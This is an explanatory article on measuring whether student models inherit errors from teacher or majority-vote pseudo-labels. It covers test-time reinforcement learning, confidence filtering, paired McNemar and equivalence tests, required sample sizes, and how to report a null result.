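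| | Leading wrong answer | Right answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| After 1 update | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| After 2 updates | 60% | 23% | 17% |
| After 3 updates | 69% | 18% | 13% |

A real update moves the model only part of the way, but He and colleagues proved that if the initial majority answer stays the majority and each update raises its probability, the model ends up always giving that answer.

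Taking more samples doesn't help if the model favours the wrong answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers questions with two possible answers, where the majority in a very large sample is wrong if each sample is less than 50% likely to be correct. At 45%, the majority of 5 samples is right about 41% of the time, and the majority of 65 samples only about 21% of the time.

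When two answers start close together, chance can decide which one wins. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, derived the probabilities. Let *g* be the initial gap between the two answers in log-odds, η the size of a training step and σ a constant for the noise in the votes. If training on one answer does not affect the others except through the vote, the runner-up wins with probability

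P(*Z* > *g* / (σ√η)),

where *Z* is a standard normal variable and the steps are small. In one simulated example, the runner-up won 30% of the time. In a real network the answers share parameters, which can shift the odds towards either of them. Hwang and colleagues tested their account on multiple-choice questions with three language models. They treated a question as decided once one answer reached a probability of 95%. In the sets of questions that they went on training for 300 steps, no other answer ever overtook the winner on any of the 1,792 decided questions.

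An evaluator should save versions of the model from early in training and repeat the experiment with several seeds, because a single run can't show whether the model was bound to settle on a wrong answer or did so by chance.

### How often the majority is wrong

Wrong majorities are common on hard questions. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) compared three sets of mathematics problems and found that the share with a wrong majority rose sharply with difficulty. *TRUER* (2026) audited the rewards given to a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Throughout training, wrong answers were rewarded more often than right answers were denied a reward, and these mistaken rewards made up 82% of all reward errors in the final part of training. The right answer was often among the model's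 samples but lost the vote.

Step-by-step reasoning can make a wrong majority more likely on the questions a model still gets wrong. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode of language models on and off without changing their weights. In all ten comparisons, two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. The overall harm was smaller than this increase suggests, because reasoning also left fewer questions on which the vote could go either way.

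Despite such errors, training on majority votes often raises accuracy substantially. In *CoRE*, Mehrish and Vascon (2026) measured an average gain of 20.4 percentage points over the untrained model across 42 combinations of model and test set. Their own method, which can sometimes recover a right answer that loses the vote, gained 21.7 points. A model can therefore improve a lot on average and still have many entrenched errors, which can be found only by counting changes on individual questions.

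### Training collapse

In longer runs on larger datasets, the gains can disappear. He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, majority-vote labels worked as well as gold labels. Later, the model's answers matched its own majority vote more and more often while its accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

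Accuracy can fall for reasons other than wrong labels. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether wrong labels were the cause, using the kind of parallel arm described above. They trained one model on all its majority-vote labels, another on the same labels with the wrong ones removed, and a third on gold labels. The first improved briefly and then deteriorated rapidly, and its labels had been getting less accurate before the drop. The second remained stable. It also trained on fewer and probably easier questions, but harder questions are unlikely to explain the first model's collapse, because the third trained on every question and scored highest.

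Other experiments show that a wrong label can do little harm beyond its own question. He and colleagues selected 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong and trained a model on them. After 100 steps, all the majority answers on these problems were wrong, but the model's accuracy had risen on two sets of competition problems it had not trained on.

In a related experiment, they trained on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding confidence instead of agreement. The model's most probable answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only strengthened the model's existing preference, whether right or wrong. An evaluator of test-time reinforcement learning therefore needs separate results for the questions the model trained on, which show whether errors became entrenched, and for new questions, which show whether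 the errors generalise.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation for the limited harm from wrong majority votes. Each training step combines the updates from many questions, and a question's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. In the first batch of one run, the majority was wrong on 76 questions. The combined update still made right answers more likely on 82% of them, because the updates from the other questions pushed the model in a useful direction. After a correction for sampling noise, training on majority votes changed five models in the same direction as training on gold labels, within the margin of error.

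This holds only while the errors have little in common, so that they average out as random errors in ordinary labels do. When Wilson and colleagues randomly reversed up to 30% of the gold rewards, the direction of the update stayed the same. When they reversed the same share by a rule that penalised the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest incorrect ones, the update no longer pointed in the right direction.

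They also checked whether training turned wrong majority answers into right ones, using a second set of samples from the same model as the baseline. On new questions, wrong majorities became right about three times as often after training as from resampling alone.

Wilson and colleagues found the close match between majority votes and gold labels for single updates at the points in training they examined. Training on gold labels still led to better majority answers in the end, and they expect majority votes to fail if training repeats the same questions until errors in the votes accumulate. Wang and colleagues' models went through their training questions twice, so the two studies do not necessarily conflict.

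### Correcting selected labels

Evidence from outside the model can stop mistakes from passing from teacher to student. Liao and colleagues added a second language model that turns each sampled solution into a short computer program, runs it and compares the result with the sampled answer. An answer that matches counts as several votes, five in their best setting. The method beat ordinary voting in all 15 comparisons. With a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, it raised accuracy from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024 and from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, all from a difficult competition, so the five-point gain there amounts to one and a half problems.

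The difference was much larger on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Training on ordinary majority votes lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while checking the solutions with a logic solver raised it to 78.5%.

The check was unreliable because the model that wrote the programs could misread a solution. With the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, the check was right only 73.2% of the time. Giving extra votes to answers that passed worked better than discarding all the others. Training with a 0.5-billion-parameter verifier gave worse results than training with ordinary voting. The verifier often wrote a program that just printed the answer it was supposed to check, so wrong answers passed.

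Wang and colleagues instead obtained gold labels for a fifth of the training questions. The choice of questions matters because some wrong labels do more harm than others. Suppose a model answers a question eight times, and five of the answers are the same wrong one. If the other three are right, training on the majority answer rewards the five wrong answers and penalises the three right ones, while a gold label would do the reverse. If all eight are wrong, a gold label would reward none of them, so the model would learn nothing from the question. By their measure, correcting the label makes twice as much difference in the first case.

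Their method, CARE, has to estimate this difference before anyone supplies the label. One small classifier predicts which majority answers are reliable, and CARE keeps the most reliable ones as pseudo-labels. Another predicts which of the remaining questions are most worth labelling. CARE requests gold labels for those and drops the rest. The table shows average scores, in per cent, on six sets of mathematics problems:

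| Training labels | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Gold labels for a random 20%, majority votes for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| CARE, with gold labels for 20% | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| Gold labels only | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Gold labels for a random fifth of the questions made almost no difference when models also trained on the majority votes for the rest. Models that trained on those gold labels alone did better. So part of CARE's advantage comes from dropping doubtful pseudo-labels, not just from correcting them.

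### Confidence filtering

Without gold labels, developers usually try to control errors with a confidence cutoff. This removes many wrong pseudo-labels but keeps the model's most confident mistakes. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang and Gondara (2026) varied the wording and other features of financial questions and measured how consistently language models answered them. Of the wrong answers, 60% had a consistency of at least 0.8, and in 77.7% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. A filter based on agreement would let these errors through.

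A fixed cutoff can also exclude fewer errors in later rounds. In the three-round example above, a cutoff of 90% would exclude 72 of the 80 original errors at the start but admit 57 of them after the third round. An evaluator should therefore report how many of the original errors pass the cutoff in each round.

The items a filter rejects are often the ones the student most needs to learn from. Jiang and colleagues note that many of them lie near the boundary between two classes. Their method selects some of the rejected images, corrects their pseudo-labels and returns them to training. It lowered the error rate in all 30 combinations of dataset and training method, by 1.5 percentage points on average. Returning the images with their original pseudo-labels gave worse results than leaving them out.

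Bou Dagher, Bu-Dager and Zegarlinski (2026), in *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification*, show that accurate pseudo-labels can add almost nothing. They sorted photographs of the sky into seven groups, such as clear sky, cumulus and mixed cloud. In one setting, they trained a classifier on 1,000 labelled photographs, used it to label another 9,000, and kept the labels it gave a probability of at least 95%. On average, they kept 5,207 labels, of which 97.6% were right, compared with 71.9% of the rejected labels. The filter removed about nine tenths of the wrong labels, leaving about 125 of them.

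But the accepted photographs were mostly easy ones. The filter accepted 91% of the clear skies, which the classifier already recognised almost perfectly, and only 16% of the mixed skies, its weakest group. After further training on both the labelled and the accepted photographs, the classifier classified 71.8% of the test photographs correctly.

Bou Dagher and colleagues also gave a control the same amount of further training on the 1,000 labelled photographs alone. It too reached 71.8%, up from 71.5%. Across six settings, with 100 to 3,999 labelled photographs, the classifier with pseudo-labels scored on average between 0.7 points lower and 0.1 points higher than its control. Without the control, the small gains in some settings would have looked like a benefit of the pseudo-labels. Any comparison between rounds of self-training therefore needs a control trained for equally long without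 the new pseudo-labels.

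## What a null result shows and what it does not

If a study finds no inherited errors, the student may have inherited none, or the study may have been unable to detect them. To tell which, a reader needs to know what the researchers measured and how many items the teacher got wrong.

### Four findings reported as "no inheritance"

A claim that a student did not inherit its teacher's errors can rest on any of these findings:

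- The student gets some teacher-wrong items right, so its recovery rate is above zero.
- Training on the teacher's labels left overall accuracy unchanged.
- The student's copy rate is not significantly higher than the control's.
- The excess copy rate lies below a stated margin, such as 5 percentage points.

Only the finding about the margin supports "little or no inheritance", and only under the conditions tested.

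Almost every student has a positive recovery rate, including one that guesses. Luo and colleagues point out that EchoDistill gave the right answer on teacher-wrong questions more often than it gave the teacher's wrong answer. But the same model also did this before training, and a student trained without the teacher repeated fewer of the teacher's errors. EchoDistill's reward excluded 97.79% of the teacher signals known to be wrong, but the student also trained on the teacher's word probabilities, so this figure doesn't show how many errors the student learned.

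Unchanged accuracy does not show that a student avoided its teacher's mistakes, because right answers elsewhere can offset copied errors. Accuracy may also have changed by too little to measure. When Khan and Misri made 10% of Laya's training labels randomly wrong, they described the loss as "not detectable but not excluded".

### Why 30 teacher-wrong items are too few

Suppose a team has 200 test messages and a teacher that is 85% accurate, so the teacher gets 30 messages wrong. Only the student repeats the teacher's error on 7 of these, and only the control does on 2. On the other 21, either both repeat it or neither does.

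The excess copy rate is (7 − 2)/30, or 17 points, which is higher than the 14 points in the earlier example with 150 items. The evidence for inheritance was strong in that example, but here the exact McNemar test gives *p* = 0.18, and the 95% interval runs from about −2 to 35 points. The team could truthfully write that it found no significant inheritance, although its best estimate is that the labels caused the student to copy a sixth of the errors. With 150 items and the same proportions, the split would be 35 to 10, and *p* would be about 0.0002.

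Items on which exactly one of the two students copies the error are called *discordant pairs*. With nine of them, the exact test reaches the 5% level only if they split at least 8 to 1. If the true excess were 14 points, as in the larger example, nine discordant pairs would split that unevenly only about a quarter of the time, so the test would usually miss a substantial effect.

A less cautious version of the test helps a little. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often several versions give a false alarm at the 5% level. Over 9,595 scenarios with no true difference, the exact test gave a false alarm only 2% of the time on average, so it is too cautious. They recommend the *mid-p* version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided *p*-value. Its false alarm rate did not exceed 5% in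 any scenario. For the split of 7 to 2 it gives *p* = 0.11, so the result remains inconclusive.

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) sets out how to work out what a paired test can detect. If *d* is the share of items that are discordant and *n* the number of items, the smallest true difference that the test will detect 80% of the time is about

2.80 × √(*d*/*n*).

If 30% of pairs are discordant, a two-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power to detect a difference of 28 percentage points with 30 items, or 12.5 points with 150. The test can detect smaller differences, but it misses them more often.

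Some evaluators set a minimum sample size in advance. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, labels any comparison with fewer than 25 pairs "insufficient sample" and reports only an interval for it. The analysis software applies this rule, so nobody can drop it while writing up the results. According to the same protocol, detecting a true three-to-one split requires about 30 discordant pairs. That means 100 teacher-wrong items in a test of inheritance with 30% discordance.

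### Testing whether the excess is small

An ordinary significance test assumes that there is no difference and checks whether the data contradict this. If they don't, the assumption may be true or the data may be too sparse. *Equivalence testing* instead assumes that the difference is large enough to matter and checks whether the data contradict that. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, describe the usual procedure, two one-sided tests. Applied to inherited errors, it works as follows:

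1. Choose a margin *m*, below which an excess copy rate would be too small to matter.
2. Test the hypothesis that the true excess is *m* or more.
3. Test the hypothesis that it is −*m* or less.
4. If the data reject both hypotheses at the 5% level, conclude that the true excess lies between −*m* and *m*.

This is the same as checking that the whole 90% interval lies between −*m* and *m*. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error at one end. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a stricter 95% interval.

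The upper end matters most for inheritance. A student that copies far fewer of the teacher's errors than the control does has not inherited them, although this result may indicate a fault in the control. An evaluator who only wants to claim that the excess is below *m* can skip step 3.

An excess can be statistically significant but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, found significant differences between the two languages for four models, but they were at most 4.8 points, well within the 10-point margin. Similarly, a student whose excess copy rate has an interval of 1 to 3 points has inherited only a few errors.

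The choice of margin can decide the conclusion. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) compares six conditions for language models that tutor in mathematics, giving 15 pairs. Three pairs were equivalent within 5 points, and all 15 within 10. An evaluator who picks the margin after seeing the results can therefore often get the desired answer. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting the margin in advance, based on the smallest effect of interest. *PRISM* (2026) added a 7-point margin at a reviewer's suggestion, after the main results had been seen, and labelled that analysis exploratory.

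Another option is to report the smallest margin the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does, so that readers can apply their own standard. For the 30-item test, that margin is 32 points.

### How many items an equivalence test needs

The required number of items follows from the width of the interval. The estimated excess has a standard error of about √(*d*/*n*), and its 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors in each direction. For the whole interval to fit between −*m* and *m*, the estimate has to land within *m* − 1.645 standard errors of zero. If the true excess is zero, the estimate lands within 1.282 standard errors of zero 80% of the time. An 80% chance of success therefore requires

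*m* = (1.645 + 1.282) × √(*d*/*n*),

or, solved for *n*,

*n* = 8.57 × *d*/*m*².

With *d* = 0.30 and *m* = 0.05, *n* is about 1,030 teacher-wrong items. Dividing by the teacher's error rate gives the size of the whole test set:

| Discordant pairs | Margin, in points | Teacher-wrong items | Test items, 85%-accurate teacher | Test items, 95%-accurate teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 260 | 1,700 | 5,100 |
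| 30% | 5 | 1,030 | 6,900 | 20,600 |
| 30% | 2 | 6,420 | 42,800 | 128,500 |
| 10% | 5 | 340 | 2,300 | 6,900 |

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) has a similar formula with 0.842 in place of 1.282, which would give about 740 teacher-wrong items instead of 1,030. That is enough for an 80% chance of showing that the excess is below 5 points, but only about a 60% chance of passing both one-sided tests.

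All these numbers apply only if the true excess is zero. If it is 2 points, it is closer to the 5-point margin, and the test needs about 2,060 teacher-wrong items to show that the excess is below that margin.

A fixed margin also becomes stricter as the teacher improves. Suppose the company with the support messages can accept inherited errors on 0.5% of all its messages. If the teacher is wrong on 15% of messages, the company can allow an excess of 3.3 points, and the test needs about 15,400 messages. If the teacher is wrong on only 5%, the company can allow an excess of 10 points, and the test needs about 5,100. The company would save a lot of labelling by deciding first how much harm it can accept.

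The evaluator has to estimate the share of discordant pairs before the test. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), which examines sample sizes in language research, predicts the overlap between two models' answers from their accuracies. For a test of inheritance, comparing two control students trained with different seeds would give a more direct estimate.

Adding training runs can partly make up for having fewer items. Much of the disagreement between a student and its control comes from the seed rather than the labels. If all of it came from the seed, averaging over five pairs of students would reduce the number of items needed from 1,030 to about 210. However, some runs may copy more errors than others overall, and only more runs can average out that variation.

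The evaluator should also save every model's answer to every item. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that two conditions were equivalent within 5 points, based on three run averages for each. It acknowledges that a paired comparison over 5,000 items would have been stronger, but this was not possible because the items' results were not linked across conditions.

### Finding more teacher errors to test

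Labelling 20,600 messages to find 1,030 errors takes a lot of work. An evaluator can reduce it by checking messages the teacher is likely to get wrong, such as those where it gives different answers in repeated runs or where an unrelated model disagrees with it.

Such a search changes which errors the test contains. Errors the teacher makes only some of the time are easy to find, but a student is more likely to learn the ones it makes every time. A test set of only these inconsistent errors could miss most of the inherited ones. The evaluator also must not choose items based on the student's or the control's answers. If the evaluator kept only the items on which the control's answer differs from the teacher's, the control's copy rate would be zero by construction, and any error the student shared with the teacher would look inherited.

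A safer method is to sample both likely and unlikely errors at known rates and weight the results. Suppose a teacher makes 1,000 errors on 20,000 messages. A filter flags 4,000 messages, which contain 700 of the errors, and the other 16,000 contain 300. The evaluator has 2,400 of the flagged messages and 3,200 of the others labelled, chosen at random:

| | Messages labelled | Teacher errors found | Errors they represent |
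|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,400 | 420 | 700 |
| Not flagged | 3,200 | 60 | 300 |
| Total | 5,600 | 480 | 1,000 |

A simple random sample of 5,600 messages would contain only 280 teacher errors. The filter finds more, but each of the 60 unflagged errors must be counted five times, which reduces the gain in precision. If discordance is equal in both groups, the weighted excess is about as precise as one from a random sample with 375 errors. That sample would take 7,500 labels, so the filter saves about a quarter of the labelling. The gold labels of the flagged messages also need a particularly careful check.

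Planted errors avoid this problem because the evaluator knows the rule behind them and can write as many test items as needed. But a precise null result for a planted error doesn't carry over to natural errors.

### Other causes of a null result

A large test can still miss inherited errors for reasons unrelated to its size.

If most of the teacher's errors are random, the student has little to learn from them. A null result is then correct for this teacher, but it doesn't show that the student would not learn systematic errors. A few systematic errors can also go undetected among many random ones. Suppose 30 of 150 errors follow a rule, and the student's rate of copying them is 30 percentage points higher than the control's. If the excess on the other 120 is zero, the overall excess is only 6 points, about half of what can be reliably detected with 150 items. Running the teacher repeatedly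 and calculating the excess only for errors that persist would make the effect easier to detect.

Wrong gold labels can dilute the effect in a similar way. In the earlier calculation, they affected about a quarter of the teacher-wrong group. If the student and the control both answer these items correctly, their copy rates rise equally, and a true excess of 15 points appears as about 11. A blind re-check of the gold labels addresses this.

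The control may also have learned the teacher's errors. This can happen if the annotators of its training labels saw the teacher's suggestions, or if the student and the control both started from a pretrained model that had trained on the teacher's text. To check the labels, the evaluator can count how many of the teacher's wrong labels also appear in the control's training set. If 40% of them do, the comparison may miss roughly 40% of the inherited errors. Detecting errors from pretraining requires a comparison with a model that has no connection to the teacher.

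Short training can also produce a null result. Li and colleagues trained some students with a version of reverse KL computed over every possible next token, not only the sampled one. After 42 steps, the Qwen3 students almost never made the planted error, but its probability had risen and was still rising. When training continued to 210 steps, all five students acquired the error. Tracking that probability helps, as does testing several checkpoints. At ten times the usual learning rate, the error appeared in some of the reverse-KL students and then largely disappeared, so a test at the end would have missed it.

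Some scoring rules hide copied errors. With two classes, a copied error looks the same as any other because only one wrong answer is possible. With free text, exact matching does not count "invoice problem" as a copy of "billing". *MisconceptDialogue* scored 2,250 tutoring dialogues both by strict matching and with a language model as judge. Strict matching recorded a failure where the judge recorded a success in 949 dialogues, and the reverse happened in only 67. Reading a sample of the student's errors shows whether the scoring rule recognises copies.

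Repairing or discarding malformed answers before scoring can also hide an inherited error. Li and colleagues studied 13 groups of checkpoints, each with at least one healthy and one failing checkpoint. When they chose the checkpoint with the best ranking quality and ignored outputs that software could not parse, they selected a failing one in 62% of the groups. Random choice would have done so in 30%. When they scored invalid outputs as zero, they never selected a failing checkpoint. Greedy decoding can hide an inherited error too, as it did with Qwen3.

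Finally, effects in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose the student repeats 20 of the teacher's errors about charges after cancellation that the control does not, and the control repeats 20 errors of other kinds that the student does not. The excess is zero, although the labels may have taught the student one of the teacher's rules. Comparing two controls with each other helps detect such effects. If the student and a control are discordant on 30% of the items, but two controls are discordant on only 15%, the labels changed something. Reporting results separately for each kind of message, with the kinds chosen in advance, can show what changed.

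EchoDistill may be an example. It got more questions right than the student fine-tuned without a teacher where the teacher was confidently wrong (43.0% against 39.2%), but fewer where the teacher was wrong and less confident (41.9% against 44.6%). Judging by the percentages, the two groups contain 316 and 1,116 questions, and neither difference is clearly larger than chance would produce.

A positive control guards against short training and coarse scoring, but not against wrong gold labels or a contaminated control.

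### A published null from MILES

*MILES* (Tong and Gong, 2026) tested whether wrong pseudo-labels harm a system that learns from its own answers. The system leaves the language model's weights unchanged. The model answers each problem several times, and if its answers agree closely enough, the majority answer becomes a pseudo-label. The system then stores short instructions drawn from the model's solutions and trains small networks to predict which instructions lead to the pseudo-label. On problems where the answers disagree, these networks choose instructions to guide further attempts.

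The test used GPT-4.1-mini on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition math problems. The model was confident on 17, and its pseudo-labels were right for 13 of those and wrong for 4. Tong and Gong trained the small networks once on all 17 problems and once on only the 13 with correct pseudo-labels. Accuracy was 60.33% with all 17 and 60.00% with the 13. They concluded that confidently wrong samples "do not adversely affect the learned memory".

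The experiment was reasonable because AIME 2025 had the largest share of wrong pseudo-labels among the study's six test sets, and removing those labels is a direct way to look for harm. But the test was very small. On confident problems, the system returns the pseudo-label whatever the networks have learned, so only the answers to the other 13 problems could change. The difference of 0.33 points amounts to one more right answer in every ten passes through the 30 problems.

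Combined, the published 95% intervals of ±1.35 and ±1.12 points give a range of about −1.4 to +2.1 points for the difference, so removing the wrong labels would probably add less than half a correct answer on these 30 problems. Accuracy without the memory was 53.33%, which means the entire memory added only about two correct answers, so four wrong labels could not have done much visible damage.

These intervals describe variation between repeated runs on the same problems but leave out the uncertainty from having so few problems. Even if the wrong labels had affected none of the 13, the 95% upper limit for the share of similar problems they affect would be 21%. If every such problem went from right to wrong, overall accuracy would fall by about 9 points.

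Removing the wrong labels also left the networks with less training data, which Tong and Gong suggest explains the slightly lower accuracy. If so, any harm from the wrong labels could have offset the benefit of the additional data. Removing four correctly labeled problems instead would have controlled for this.

The experiment also measured only how wrong labels affect the choice of instructions, not whether a model copies them. The language model did not train on the pseudo-labels, and by design its four confident wrong answers were the same in both versions. A small effect on the choice of instructions is plausible because a solution with a wrong final answer can still contain useful steps. Raters scored the correctness of individual steps at 1.40 out of 2 in confidently wrong cases and 1.85 in confidently right ones.

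The comparison could have been repeated on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, where the same model was confidently wrong on 32 questions and uncertain on 39. That test would have included eight times as many wrong labels and three times as many answers that could change.

### What a strong null leaves open

A test with plenty of items may show that the excess copy rate is below 5 points, but that result may not hold under other conditions. Another teacher may make more systematic errors, and another set of messages may contain more of the cases on which this teacher fails. Longer training may also change the result. Li and colleagues write that the absence of an error after a short run means "slow transfer, not none".

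A null result after one round of training also doesn't show what happens when the student becomes the next teacher. An excess of 4 points would pass the test, but if each round added as much, the excess would reach 12 points after three rounds. The result also doesn't cover memorised labels, because the test uses only new items. If the company ran its classifier over the original 10,000 messages to clean up its archive, the classifier could repeat many of the teacher's 800 errors.

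### False positives

A positive result can also mislead. A single pair of training runs may differ because of the random seed, and a control that is a better model will copy fewer errors of any kind. Testing many subgroups produces false positives too. With 20 independent subgroups and no true effect, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 64%.

Wrong gold labels can make a student appear to inherit errors when it doesn't. If the control has learned a mistake from the gold labels that the teacher doesn't make, the student gives the teacher's correct answer, and the evaluator counts it as a copied error because it differs from the gold label. In a very large test, even a trivial excess is statistically significant. With 10,000 teacher-wrong items and 30% discordance, an excess of about 1.1 points is enough. Repeating the comparison with new seeds and freshly checked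 items guards against most of these errors, and comparing the excess with the margin shows whether it is large enough to matter.

### Reporting a null result

A team with 30 teacher-wrong items should call its result inconclusive and give the interval. A team with an adequate test could write a paragraph like this one, in which all the numbers are invented:

The teacher was wrong on 1,050 of 7,000 new messages, according to gold labels that three reviewers checked without seeing its answers. The student gave the teacher's wrong answer on 328 of these messages (31.2%), and a control student trained on gold labels did so on 319 (30.4%). These counts include 162 messages where only the student gave that answer and 153 where only the control did. The excess copy rate, which is the student's rate minus the control's, is 0.9 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.9 to 3.6. The interval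 lies within the 5-point margin we chose before training. In three more pairs of training runs, the excess was between −0.8 and 1.7 points. As a positive control, we trained another student on labels with a planted error, and it repeated that error on 84% of the relevant test messages. These results suggest little or no inheritance of this teacher's errors on new messages from the same source, after one round of training and with only the student's top answer scored. We did not test other teachers, longer training, further rounds or the messages in the training set.
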